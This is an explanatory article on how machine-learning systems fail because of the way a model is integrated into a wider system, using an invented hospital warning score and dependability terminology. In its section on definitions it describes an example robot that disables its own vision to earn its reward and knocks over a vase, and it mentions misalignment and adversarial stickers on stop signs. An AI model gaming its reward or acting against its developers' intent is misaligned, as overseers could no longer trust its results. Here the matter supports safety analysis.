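# Failure in Machine-Learning Systems: When Harm Comes from How a Model Is Built into a Larger System

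## What is a machine-learning system, and what does it mean for one to fail?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. The result is a model, a function learned from data that turns inputs into predictions, scores, text or actions. A model has effects only through the software that supplies its inputs, the rules that act on its outputs, and the people who read those outputs or live with the results. The model and these other parts make up a machine-learning system, and integration refers to everything that connects the model to the rest. A system fails when it behaves in unintended and harmful ways. This can happen because the model is poor, or because the system's makers integrated a sound model incorrectly.

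### A model on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital wants early notice of patients who are about to get worse. Every few minutes, a data feed copies each patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results from the hospital's records. A model takes those numbers and returns a score between 0 and 1, estimating the chance that the patient will deteriorate in the next several hours. If the score exceeds a threshold that someone at the hospital chose, a warning appears on a screen at the nurses' station. A nurse reads the warning, walks to the bed and decides whether to call a doctor, who decides on treatment.

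The model only produces a score. Two hospitals could run the same model and still have very different systems, because one set the threshold lower or put the display screen in a corridor that the night staff rarely use.

People choose where to draw a system's boundary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities across a boundary. Each component is also a system, down to the level where its internal structure is no longer of interest. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be another machine. The threshold rule is therefore a user of the model, the nurse is a user of the warning software, and the patient is a user of the ward, and correct service means something different at each boundary.

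Engineers often draw the system's boundary around the technology alone. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 160 papers and code repositories and divides an AI system into six layers: the service people use, the model, the framework, the toolkit, the platform and the infrastructure. None of these layers includes the nurse. This boundary is suitable for explaining why a service went down, but it is too narrow for explaining why a patient came to harm, because treatment happens, or fails to happen, outside it.

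### Fault, error, failure

Specialists in fault-tolerant computing set up a joint committee on terminology in 1980, and the paper by Avižienis and colleagues is a late product of that effort. It centers on three linked terms. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

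Suppose the fault on the ward concerns a unit of measurement. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Some laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre and others in millimoles per litre, and one millimole per litre equals about nine milligrams per decilitre. The model learned from records in milligrams. The programmers who wrote the data feed made it copy the number and drop the unit. This causes no errors for two years, because the hospital's laboratory also reports in milligrams. Then the laboratory replaces its analyser with one that reports in millimoles.

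That night a patient's lactate is 5 millimoles per litre, which is alarmingly high. The model should receive the equivalent in milligrams per decilitre, 45, but it receives 5. That would be a normal value in milligrams per decilitre, so even a check for impossible values would let it through. This 5 is the error, a wrong state inside the system that has no outward sign yet. The model computes a low score from it. It is computing exactly the function it learned, and the score might be good for a patient whose lactate really was 5 milligrams per decilitre. Because the score is below the threshold, the nurse gets no warning about a patient who needs one. The warning software has now failed, because the error has reached the boundary between the software and its user.

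The fault was present throughout the two trouble-free years. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, and they call the input that makes it active the activation pattern, which here is the first result in millimoles. They note that most internal faults cycle between dormant and active. If the old analyser came back into service for a week, this fault would be dormant again for that week. Yu and colleagues list similar data faults, such as text in the wrong encoding or an integer where the software expects a string. Those have a fair chance of stopping the program at once, but a number in the wrong unit has the right format and type, so the program keeps running.

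Several failures occurred that same night if one looks at smaller parts of the system. The feed gave the model a wrong number, which was a failure of the feed and an external fault for the model. The warning software's failure was in turn a fault in the ward, the larger system that contains it. The chain from fault to error to failure has no natural end, because each failure becomes a fault one level up.

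The ward may still avoid failing its patient. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error becomes a failure depends on the system's structure, especially any redundancy, intentional or not, and on what the system does next. For example, a nurse on a routine round may notice that the patient is grey and breathless. The system may also overwrite the wrong state or never use it. The result from a second blood sample, which an outside laboratory measures in milligrams, may replace the 5 before the model computes its next score.

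Nothing on the ward signalled that anything was wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure and reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all. In machine learning, "silent failure" has come to mean nearly the opposite. The system keeps running and passes its health checks while its outputs are wrong, as happened in the lactate case.

The definition calls a fault the "adjudged" cause, so identifying one takes judgment. An inquiry might name the feed that dropped the unit, the laboratory that changed units without telling anyone, or the hospital that never tested the feed after the change. Avižienis and colleagues observe that later examination often traces system failures to several coexisting faults.

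Now suppose that the feed's written specification required only that it pass on every result within a minute, and the feed did so. For Avižienis and colleagues it has still failed, because they measure failure against a system's purpose and treat a document that describes this purpose badly as containing a specification fault. In *Engineering a Safer World*, by contrast, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2012) holds that a component that meets its specified requirements has not failed, even if those requirements are bad for the larger system. In her usage, an accident can therefore happen without any component failing. An engineer who says that a part "works" usually means, in line with Leveson's usage, that it does what its specification requires.

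### The same words in other vocabularies

In the chain of Laprie and Avižienis, an error comes after a fault, but in other fields it can come before. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that the meanings of these terms vary across standards and adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary for systems and software engineering. It defines an error as a wrong state of the system or a human action that produces an incorrect result, a fault as the manifestation of an error in software, and a failure as the loss of the ability to perform a required function within specified limits. By these definitions, the programmers' oversight is an error and the code that drops the unit is a fault.

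In *The landscape of software failure cause models*, Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016) sorted 156 papers on why software fails and found the same confusion. "Error" in the IEEE's software glossary corresponds to "fault" in Laprie's terms, and many of the papers dealt only with defects in source code. They also define a software fault narrowly, as a minimal set of deviations from correct code.

That narrowing fits machine learning badly. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, points out that data essentially determines how a learned component behaves, as instructions do for a classical algorithm. A fault can therefore be in the data even when no line of code is wrong. Ordinary software has the same weakness. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) recalls the outage of July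 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file and 8.5 million Windows systems went down. The file was data, and the company had validated its last release of code months earlier.

In machine-learning theory, "error" also means the distance between what a model computes and the right answer, and Delseny and colleagues use footnotes to mark the passages where they mean it that way. From here on, "fault", "error" and "failure" have the meanings that Laprie and Avižienis gave them. The machine-learning sense appears only in the phrase "model error", which means a model output that is wrong by the measure the model's makers built it to meet.

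### Hazard and accident, reliability and safety

A failure need not cause harm. To describe harm, safety engineers also use the terms "accident" and "hazard", which Thomas (2013) defines in teaching slides on hazard analysis. An accident is an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, such as injury, property damage or pollution. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the surroundings.

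If the patient with high lactate suffers organ damage because treatment came hours late, the organ damage is the accident. The hazard is the state just before it, in which the patient is getting worse, the screen shows nothing, and the staff rely on the screen. This state may pass without harm in the afternoon, when a nurse is at the next bed, but may lead to an accident at four in the morning, when one nurse covers the whole ward. A hazard does not require a computer error. The patient would be in the same danger if every number were right but the screen hung where the night nurse never passed.

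Khlaaf distinguishes a hazard from a risk, which combines the hazard's severity with the probability that it becomes reality. In one example, the hazard is that a language model produces text biased against some groups. Khlaaf rates its severity as critical and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. Analysts start from hazards because it is often hard to determine how individual failures relate to accidents.

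Reliability and safety are different properties, and treating a reliable system as a safe one causes much confusion. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. A chemical plant is reliable but unsafe if it makes its product as planned year after year while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. Conversely, an operator who departs from the prescribed procedure because following it would cause an accident makes the plant safer, even though the operator is unreliable when measured against the procedure.

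The two properties can also conflict. Warning software on the ward could shut itself down and sound a tone whenever the incoming data looked doubtful, and the nurses would then go back to hourly rounds. The software would be out of service more often, but the patients might well be safer.

Khlaaf thinks that AI developers in particular have blurred this distinction by equating safety with a system doing what its makers intend. The requirement that an automated car shall take the appropriate lane for an approaching turn is a system requirement, because it expresses what the car is for. A safety requirement limits how the car may pursue that purpose. For example, the car shall not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

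Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that safety, unlike reliability, cannot belong to a single part. An engineer can examine one valve and reach conclusions about its reliability, but whether the plant is acceptably safe depends on how the valve's behaviour relates to the other components and often to the world outside the plant. The same component may be safe in one system and dangerous in another. A machine-learning model is also a component, so a hospital cannot infer the safety of its ward from the model's test results.

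### Why "wrong output" is an awkward test

From the start, developers expect a machine-learning model to produce some wrong outputs, so a wrong output doesn't by itself mean that the system has failed. Yu and colleagues come close to treating every wrong output as a failure when they count semantically incorrect text among the failures of an AI service. That test works fairly well for conventional programs. If payroll software miscalculates one salary, it has a fault that a programmer can look for and remove.

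Delseny and colleagues, who consider only models that finish learning before they enter service, divide a model's expected error into three parts. Let *f* be the true, unknown relation between the inputs and the right answers. The designers choose a family of functions to search, and the approximation error is the gap between *f* and the closest member of that family. The estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample, so the best function they allow may differ from that closest member. The optimisation error is the gap that remains if the training procedure settles on a function that is good but not the best. On the ward, the course of an illness may be more complicated than any function in the family, and the old records describe different patients from those now being treated. All three errors can occur without anyone making a mistake, and common faults such as the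 lost unit add to them.

If a model's estimates of risk are accurate, about one in five patients who score 0.2 will deteriorate, so a low score for a patient who then collapses is not evidence that something is broken. High scores are hard to check because staff act on them. When a nurse responds to a warning and the patient stays well, the case looks like a false alarm in the records, even though the nurse's response may have prevented the deterioration.

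Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, applies Leslie Valiant's phrase "probably approximately correct" to the results of generative AI and concludes that assurance about them can only be probabilistic. Shaw would replace correctness with "sufficient correctness". For each application, engineers would decide which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs. They would require more confidence when failure would have worse consequences or when a person is less likely to notice trouble in time. The same model could be good enough for a screen that a nurse watches but not nearly good enough to start a drug infusion by itself.

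This can fit into Avižienis and colleagues' chain because they define a dependability failure as well as a single service failure. A dependability failure occurs when a system's service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The definition suits a model well, since its specification can state a tolerable rate of errors. But a rate is an average over many patients. If few patients on the ward have high lactate, the share of missed cases could stay within the limit after the change of analyser, and a fault that someone could have repaired in an afternoon would go unnoticed.

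A model's error rate can show that it has failed only if somebody has set a limit for that rate. Leveson notes that when a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, nobody says that the brakes failed, because they were not designed for that situation. Failure is relative to requirements and to assumed conditions of use, and where there are none, stated or assumed, any behaviour is acceptable. A hospital that installs a model without deciding how many missed patients it would tolerate, and among which kinds of patient, has no basis for saying that the model has failed, even if patients come to harm.

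## Where does the definition come from, and what does each part of it require?

The patients on that ward come to harm whether or not anyone set a limit for the model's errors. A definition can therefore start from the harm, as an influential one in machine learning does. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted to move the debate about AI accidents away from superintelligent machines and towards practical problems that researchers could study with existing methods. They use "accident" for something a system does, whereas safety engineers use it for the resulting loss, so the paper's term is closer to "failure", with harm added as a condition.

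### Three wordings in one paper

Amodei and colleagues define an accident three times, and the three versions cover different events. The paper's abstract defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real-world AI system poorly. Poor design includes both the warning screen placed where the night nurse never passed and the data feed that dropped the unit from a lactate result. This definition excludes harm from a well-designed system, such as when an operator ignores a clear warning. The abstract gives no test for judging whether a design was poor. In *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications*, two aerospace engineers, Xu and Saleh (2020), presented this version to reliability engineers as the definition of accidents in machine learning.

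The introduction has a narrower version, in which the harmful behaviour emerges when developers specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or make other implementation errors related to machine learning. An objective function is a formula that scores how well a model is doing, and training adjusts the model to improve that score. The badly placed screen falls outside this version, since hanging a screen has nothing to do with machine learning. The lost unit is a borderline case, because it was an ordinary programming mistake that would have caused errors just as bad in a hand-written rule as it did in the model.

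In the paper's second section, Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a situation in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built and deployed for it produced "harmful and unexpected results". This definition names no cause, and they remark that the problem arises in almost any engineering discipline. But "unexpected" is stricter than "unintended". A hospital may choose a threshold knowing that it will miss one deteriorating patient in ten. The hospital expects those misses, though it doesn't intend them, so they are not accidents under this definition. They could be accidents under the abstract's definition if the threshold was a poor choice. The definition also refers to the designer's task, so it is unclear whether it applies when someone later puts the system to a different use and harm follows.

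The paper's examples are narrower than its abstract. They feature an imaginary robot that cleans offices, and Amodei and colleagues sort them by where in the making of the robot something went wrong:

- The designer writes down the wrong objective, which would lead to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or it earns its reward for seeing no mess by disabling its own vision.
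- The designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object.
- The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong. The robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or it uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

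The factory example stands out because somebody had to put the robot there. One engineer could say that the model was not robust to a new setting, and another that the factory's managers had built an office robot into the wrong system. They might agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the robot's makers had ever promised it would work in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues also thought that systems that only make recommendations typically have less potential to cause harm than machines that directly control an industrial process. That may be why screens, thresholds and operators hardly appear in their examples. This view is reasonable as long as the person reading the recommendation has another source of information. A nurse who relies on the screen at night has no other source until the next round.

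### Two later ways of dividing failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written by engineers and lawyers from Microsoft and Harvard, classifies failures mainly by motive. A failure is intentional if an adversary causes it, for instance to force a wrong classification or to steal the model. It is unintentional if the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The paper lists eleven kinds of attack and six kinds of unintended failure, and it cites the 2016 paper as an earlier account of the unintended kind. By its count, seven of the eleven attacks involve no unauthorised access in the ordinary sense, so an engineer who checks only permissions will often be unable to tell an attack from normal use.

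"Formally correct" is a good description of the robot that disables its own vision, since the robot does earn full marks. It fits other entries on the same list poorly. One is the image recogniser that becomes less accurate when fog or noise spoils the picture, and then gives wrong answers. Another is a pair of learning agents that had reached a goal in a simulation without touching lava, but could no longer avoid the lava when researchers moved it slightly. The agents' behaviour was formally correct only in the sense that the programs ran as written, and almost anything a model does short of crashing would meet that standard.

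The entry closest to integration is "incomplete testing", which means that nobody tested the system in the realistic conditions it was meant for. For example, wind knocking down a stop sign is a more realistic problem for a self-driving car than the one researchers worry about, an attacker tampering with the model's input. Better sign recognition can't help if the sign is missing, so the car needs another source of information, such as a map that marks the junction.

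Microsoft later classified failures by the kind of damage instead of by motive. Its taxonomy for AI agents, described in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), separates security failures, in which a system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. One safety failure is a system serving some users worse than others without being instructed to.

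The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, popularised a division of AI failures into three types. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), written for policymakers, illustrates each type with invented scenarios. In a failure of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. For example, a power company uses software that switches plants on and off according to forecast profits. When an engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, the software detects a huge surplus of electricity and within seconds shuts down enough plants to black out a region. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. A new version of the same software rejects obviously false data, but during a heat wave it runs the plants to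 profit from high prices until the turbines break, because its algorithm doesn't account for wear. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system. For example, a tanker's vision system misses floating debris in fog after captains have started to skip the human lookout.

In all of these scenarios, the harm also depended on how the model was built into the larger system, which the labels do not capture. The first blackout required a connection that let one public feed shut down several plants, with no delay and no second source. Skipping the lookout was a staffing decision. Even the turbines would have survived if a separate controller had enforced their physical limits.

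The division began as a way to organize research, which helps explain the gap. Arnold and Toner credit it to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, and the announcement *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* quotes Ortega and Maini describing the three categories as "areas of technical AI safety". CSET's companion overview states that it does not cover how to integrate AI into existing networks or how to train operators, though it considers both worth substantial attention. Arnold and Toner do list system complexity among the conditions that make accidents more likely. They write that where components depend on each other in opaque ways, a flaw in the AI sends "ripple effects" through the whole system. This account covers flaws that start in the AI and spread through integration, but leaves out harm that starts in the connections between components.

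### A wide reading and a narrow one

These texts support two readings of "failure". The wide reading covers any unintended harm from a machine-learning system, wherever the cause lies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" in this way and adds that the word does not imply every component malfunctions. The narrow reading covers only harm that comes from integrating the model wrongly.

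No published definition appears to use the narrow reading. The closest is "integration harm", which Hoffmann (2025) describes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* as an unintended consequence of deployment in a given context, but this category does not require anyone to have integrated the system wrongly. The 2016 paper gives the narrow reading little support. Its abstract fits that reading if "design" means the design of the whole system, but its introduction mainly lists causes in the objective and the learning.

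A regulator who counts injuries needs the wide reading, but an engineer deciding whether to retrain a model or rebuild the system around it needs the narrow one. Retraining cannot fix a problem such as a screen placed in a corridor.

### Behaviour

Both readings concern the behaviour of the system, which includes doing nothing, as when the nurses' screen stays blank. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, express this with a formula from requirements engineering, the study of what a system must do and for whom:

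*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

*D* stands for the assumptions about the surroundings, *S* for the specification of the machine, and *R* for the requirements of the people with a stake in the system. The symbol ⊨ means that whenever *D* and *S* hold, *R* holds. If *D* is incomplete or unrealistic, the system can violate *R* even though *S* looks correct.

Bennaceur and colleagues applied this to a simulated car with two main parts, a model that detects pedestrians and a conventional controller that brakes. A search program generated scenes with different pedestrian sizes, clothing, crossing directions and weather, and the simulator recorded what the car did. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with bad weather, some where the pedestrian crossed from left to right, and some with children, who appear small. They then checked each violation of *R* against the conditions for which the designers intended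 the car. If the scene fell outside those conditions, they called the failure "spurious" and treated it as a breach of the assumptions. They concluded from the case of extreme fog that the designers had not set the conditions carefully enough.

The filter makes sense for engineers refining requirements, but it is too strict for a definition based on harm. If the car hits a pedestrian in fog, the pedestrian is injured whether or not the plan covered fog. Somebody let the car drive in fog, or built it without a way to detect fog and stop. On the narrow reading, this case is a strong candidate for an integration failure.

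### Unintended

Sources differ on whose intention counts. Amodei and colleagues refer to the designer's, while *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, refers to the user's. The 2026 study also requires that the behaviour arise from harmless instructions without manipulation by an attacker, and that the agent take coordinated steps towards a harmful outcome. The last requirement excludes general mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder by accident, though the wide reading would include that deletion if the loss did harm.

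A third yardstick is the purpose for which the provider presents the system. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 AI incidents, codes cases by whether the use that led to the harm fitted that purpose, regardless of whether the system worked. Suppose a hospital manager uses the ward's warning score to choose which patients go home early, and one of them collapses. Under the paper's coding rules, this is misuse because the provider offered the score for a different purpose. The harm is still unintended on the wide reading, because the manager did not mean to hurt anyone.

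The introduction of the 2016 paper counts harm as accidental even when developers are "not careful about the learning process". Two later papers define accidents more narrowly. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) calls a failure accidental only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have, and perhaps should have. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "accident" for harm that occurs even though the developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices. It also separates accidents from misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

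The looser requirement, that nobody responsible for building or running the system intended the harm, suits this subject better. Requiring that the harm was unforeseeable would exclude many integration failures. For example, anyone who had tested the ward's data feed after the laboratory changed its analyser could have found the missing unit.

### Harmful

Amodei and colleagues don't list the harms that count, but they treat a broken vase as one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does provide a list. Under its definition, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition applies whether or not the harm was intended. The OECD uses the term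 "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The definition of failure that Khlaaf adopts does not require harm. Suppose the ward's screen goes blank for an hour and a nurse on a routine round happens to catch the one patient who is getting worse. The system has failed by that definition. The event is a hazard in the OECD's terms, and it is not yet a failure on either the wide or the narrow reading.

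Under the harm condition, whether the same fault in the same feed counts therefore depends on luck, such as where a nurse was walking. A hospital that logged only harmful cases would leave out the harmless ones, which are its best warnings.

### Caused by integration

The narrow reading adds a condition about the cause, the hardest one to apply. One test is to keep the model the same, correct the connection, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. If the feed on the ward had converted the unit, the nurse would have got a warning. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar distinction drawn by a Chinese court in a case about the application AlienChat. The court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material and placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the output.

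On its own, this test is too broad. Almost any wrong output would be harmless if a second person checked it, so almost every model error could count as an integration failure. The integration must also have been wrong by some standard, meaning the integrators failed to do something they should have done.

The model's specification can supply that standard. Suppose the supplier states that the score misses up to one in ten deteriorating patients. The hospital cancels its nurses' rounds, the score misses one in ten, and some of those patients come to harm. The cause lies in the integration, because the hospital knew to expect these misses and had nothing in place to catch them. If the score misses four in ten, at least part of the cause lies in the model. If the supplier never stated a rate, there is no agreed way to separate the two causes.

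### Six cases

The table applies both readings to six invented cases.

| Case | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless misclassification.** A photo album labels a dog as a cat, and the owner laughs. | No. Nobody comes to harm. | No, for the same reason. |
| **Server outage.** A power cut blanks the ward's screen for an hour, and a patient gets treatment too late. | Yes. | Only if the hospital should have had a fallback, such as an alarm that sounds when the screen goes dark. |
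| **Attack.** A vandal puts stickers on a stop sign, and a driverless car misses the sign and hits a cyclist. | Yes if the designer's intention counts, no if the vandal's does. | Only if the makers should have given the car a second source, such as a map. |
| **Tool built to harm.** A swindler's program writes letters that trick pensioners out of their savings. | No. The harm is the purpose. | No, for the same reason. |
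| **Wrong objective.** Developers train a routing model to minimise delivery time and nothing else. It sends vans past a school at closing time, and one hits a child. | Yes. | No. The fault lies in what the developers trained the model to do. |
| **Good score, wrong decision.** A manager uses an accurate warning score to choose who goes home early, and a patient collapses at home. | Yes. | Yes. The model did its job, and the manager connected it to the wrong decision. |

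How the outage is classified depends on which text is used. Yu and colleagues would count an unreachable service as a failure even if no patient suffered. The introduction of the 2016 paper would exclude it, because a power cut is not an error in machine learning. If the outage hit a power company instead of a ward, the OECD could count the disruption itself as the harm.

The two later taxonomies differ on where the attack belongs. Siva Kumar and colleagues place it among intentional failures, while Arnold and Toner include a similar case among their accidents, under robustness. In their scenario, insurgents paint patterns on school buses so that an air force's targeting software marks the buses as enemy vehicles, and analysts order strikes on them. Only the insurgents wanted that result. Under the narrow reading, the motive matters less than whether the makers should have expected interference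 and prepared for it.

The narrow reading loses most by excluding wrong objectives, because that rules out the best-known examples in the 2016 paper, including the vase. The wrong objective also shows how easily the boundary can move. Suppose the developers had trained the model only to predict travel times, and ordinary software then picked the fastest route. The vans would still pass the same school at the same hour, but the omission would be in the software that uses the predictions, so the narrow reading would count the child's injury as an integration failure.

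## How can a system do harm when its model predicts well?

The travel-time model in that example could be accurate to the minute and the vans would still pass the school. Whether a model's output is right and whether its system does harm are separate questions, so there are four combinations. On the hospital ward they look like this:

| | No patient comes to harm | A patient comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
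| **The model is right** | The score is high for a patient who is getting worse. A nurse sees the warning and treatment starts in time. | The score is high, but the nurses have dozens of other warnings to answer and arrive too late. |
| **The model is wrong** | The score is low for a patient who is getting worse, but a nurse on a routine round notices. | The score is low, no warning appears, and nobody comes. |

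A test on old records measures only how often the model is right, which is the difference between the rows. The difference between the columns depends on how many nurses are on duty, how they respond to a warning, and how treatment affects the patient.

Some definitions of failure cover only the bottom row. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines a safety-related failure as a wrong model output that later checks don't adequately correct, so that it can lead to an unsafe action. This definition suits the paper's main example, a car that has to detect pedestrians, but it leaves out the top right-hand cell, where no output is wrong.

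### Four probabilities

Let *s* be a situation, meaning the patient's condition and whatever else matters on the ward at the time. Let *o* be the model's output and *a* the action that follows, where doing nothing counts as an action. Then

P(harm) = Σ P(*s*) × P(*o* | *s*) × P(*a* | *s*, *o*) × P(harm | *s*, *a*)

The sum runs over every combination of situation, output and action. Each term multiplies the chance that the situation arises, the chance that the model gives that output in that situation, the chance that this action follows, and the chance that the action leads to harm. The last factor doesn't include the output because the output can hurt a patient only through what somebody does or fails to do in response.

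A model's test score measures only the second factor. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of stable patients whom it does not flag. Each averages the second factor over one of these two groups.

Even that measurement depends on the first factor, because the test records represent the situations the system will meet. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs in something as complex as driving, so a measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road. The paper's practical formula counts every tested input equally, which assumes that all of them are equally likely.

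Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose that engineers use a model's error rate to calculate the probability of a hazard. The calculation would use an upper bound on the error, which is the error measured in tests plus a margin that depends on the model's complexity. For deep neural networks, the bounds available at the time were still orders of magnitude too loose. Engineers also can't do the calculation until they understand how the model's errors lead to the hazard, so they need the other factors anyway. They must also consider the hazard's severity, because risk depends on both severity and probability.

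### A more sensitive model that helps fewer patients

The third factor, the action, can undo an improvement in the second. In an invented example, 200 of the 10,000 patients who pass through the ward's system deteriorate. The nurses have time to answer 400 warnings, and they in effect choose which ones at random because all warnings look alike on the screen.

| | 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 85% specificity |
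|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 180 | 190 |
| False alarms among the 9,800 others | 980 | 1,470 |
| Warnings in total | 1,160 | 1,660 |
| Chance that a nurse answers a given warning | 34% | 24% |
| Deteriorating patients whom the nurses reach | about 62 | about 46 |

A hospital worried about missed patients might well choose the second setting, because it flags ten more of the people who need help. But the nurses would reach sixteen fewer of those people, because they can make only 400 visits and the share of warnings that are genuine falls from about 16% to 11%. They would reach more with the second setting only if they could answer more than about 1,570 warnings.

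The loss occurs because the nurses choose patients at random, which is part of the integration, so retraining the model is not the obvious remedy. Suppose both columns come from one model and the hospital only lowered the threshold. If the screen listed patients by score and the nurses started at the top, they would visit the same 400 people under either threshold, and the lower one would do no damage.

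Whether reaching 62 patients is good or bad depends on what the system replaced. 400 random visits would reach about eight deteriorating patients, so the warnings are a large improvement over random visits. But if the warnings had replaced nursing rounds that used to reach 100, patients would be worse off.

Nurses don't choose at random, but experiments suggest that it is hard to foresee how people will act on a model's predictions. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) tested whether calibrating a model brought people's decisions closer to its predictions, and found that calibration alone did not necessarily do this. Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed probabilities using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities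 when they make choices. The participants took no real-world action, so the result may not apply to a hospital ward.

A worse-calibrated model can improve people's judgement more than a better-calibrated one. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people estimated the probability that a cell was a blast, an immature blood cell. The group shown the model's original, miscalibrated scores at first underestimated this probability by about 0.13, but ended with an error close to zero. The group shown recalibrated scores improved by about half as much, but it also started closer to the truth and ended in much the same place. The study is therefore weak evidence for preferring bad calibration, but it shows that users' calibration can differ from the model's.

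### Errors that never reach a patient

Conversely, a system can do little harm even when its model is often wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model proposes drug doses and gets 1% of them wrong, and that a separate program checks each dose and misses 5% of the wrong ones. The model makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 doses. If the check's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, 50 wrong doses get through, or 0.05% of all doses.

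Now suppose half of the errors come from a wrong body weight in the patient's record, and the checking program reads the same record. It will approve all 500 of those doses. It will also miss 25 of the other 500, so 525 wrong doses get through, or 0.525%. That is more than ten times as many as before, although the model's error rate hasn't changed and the check still misses only 5% of the other errors.

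Safety engineers use diagrams called fault trees to combine the causes of a hazard, and the results can be wrong if someone multiplies probabilities that aren't independent. Burton calls the share of errors that checks catch in operation the diagnostic coverage, and wants engineers to establish it separately for each class of error. For pedestrians whom a camera model overlooks, Burton suggests comparing the image with radar data, since a second sensor may not fail for the same reason. Scattered errors are fairly easy to filter out, but errors in several consecutive images are harder to catch. Missed pedestrians are also harder to catch than false alarms. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show these differences.

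### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

An accurate medical model can do most damage through the last factor, the harm that follows from an action. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

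Another of the methods learned rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. As Caruana explained in a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, asthmatics are at lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. A hospital that kept them at home because the model predicted a low risk would have withheld the treatment that made their risk low.

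No test on the old records could have exposed this, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so the asthma rule improved predictions there. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the rule too. They could have corrected that one pattern, but they could not inspect the network for similar ones, perhaps concerning pregnant women, so they never used it on patients. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the weight on asthma directly.

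In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed one of the datasets with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it.

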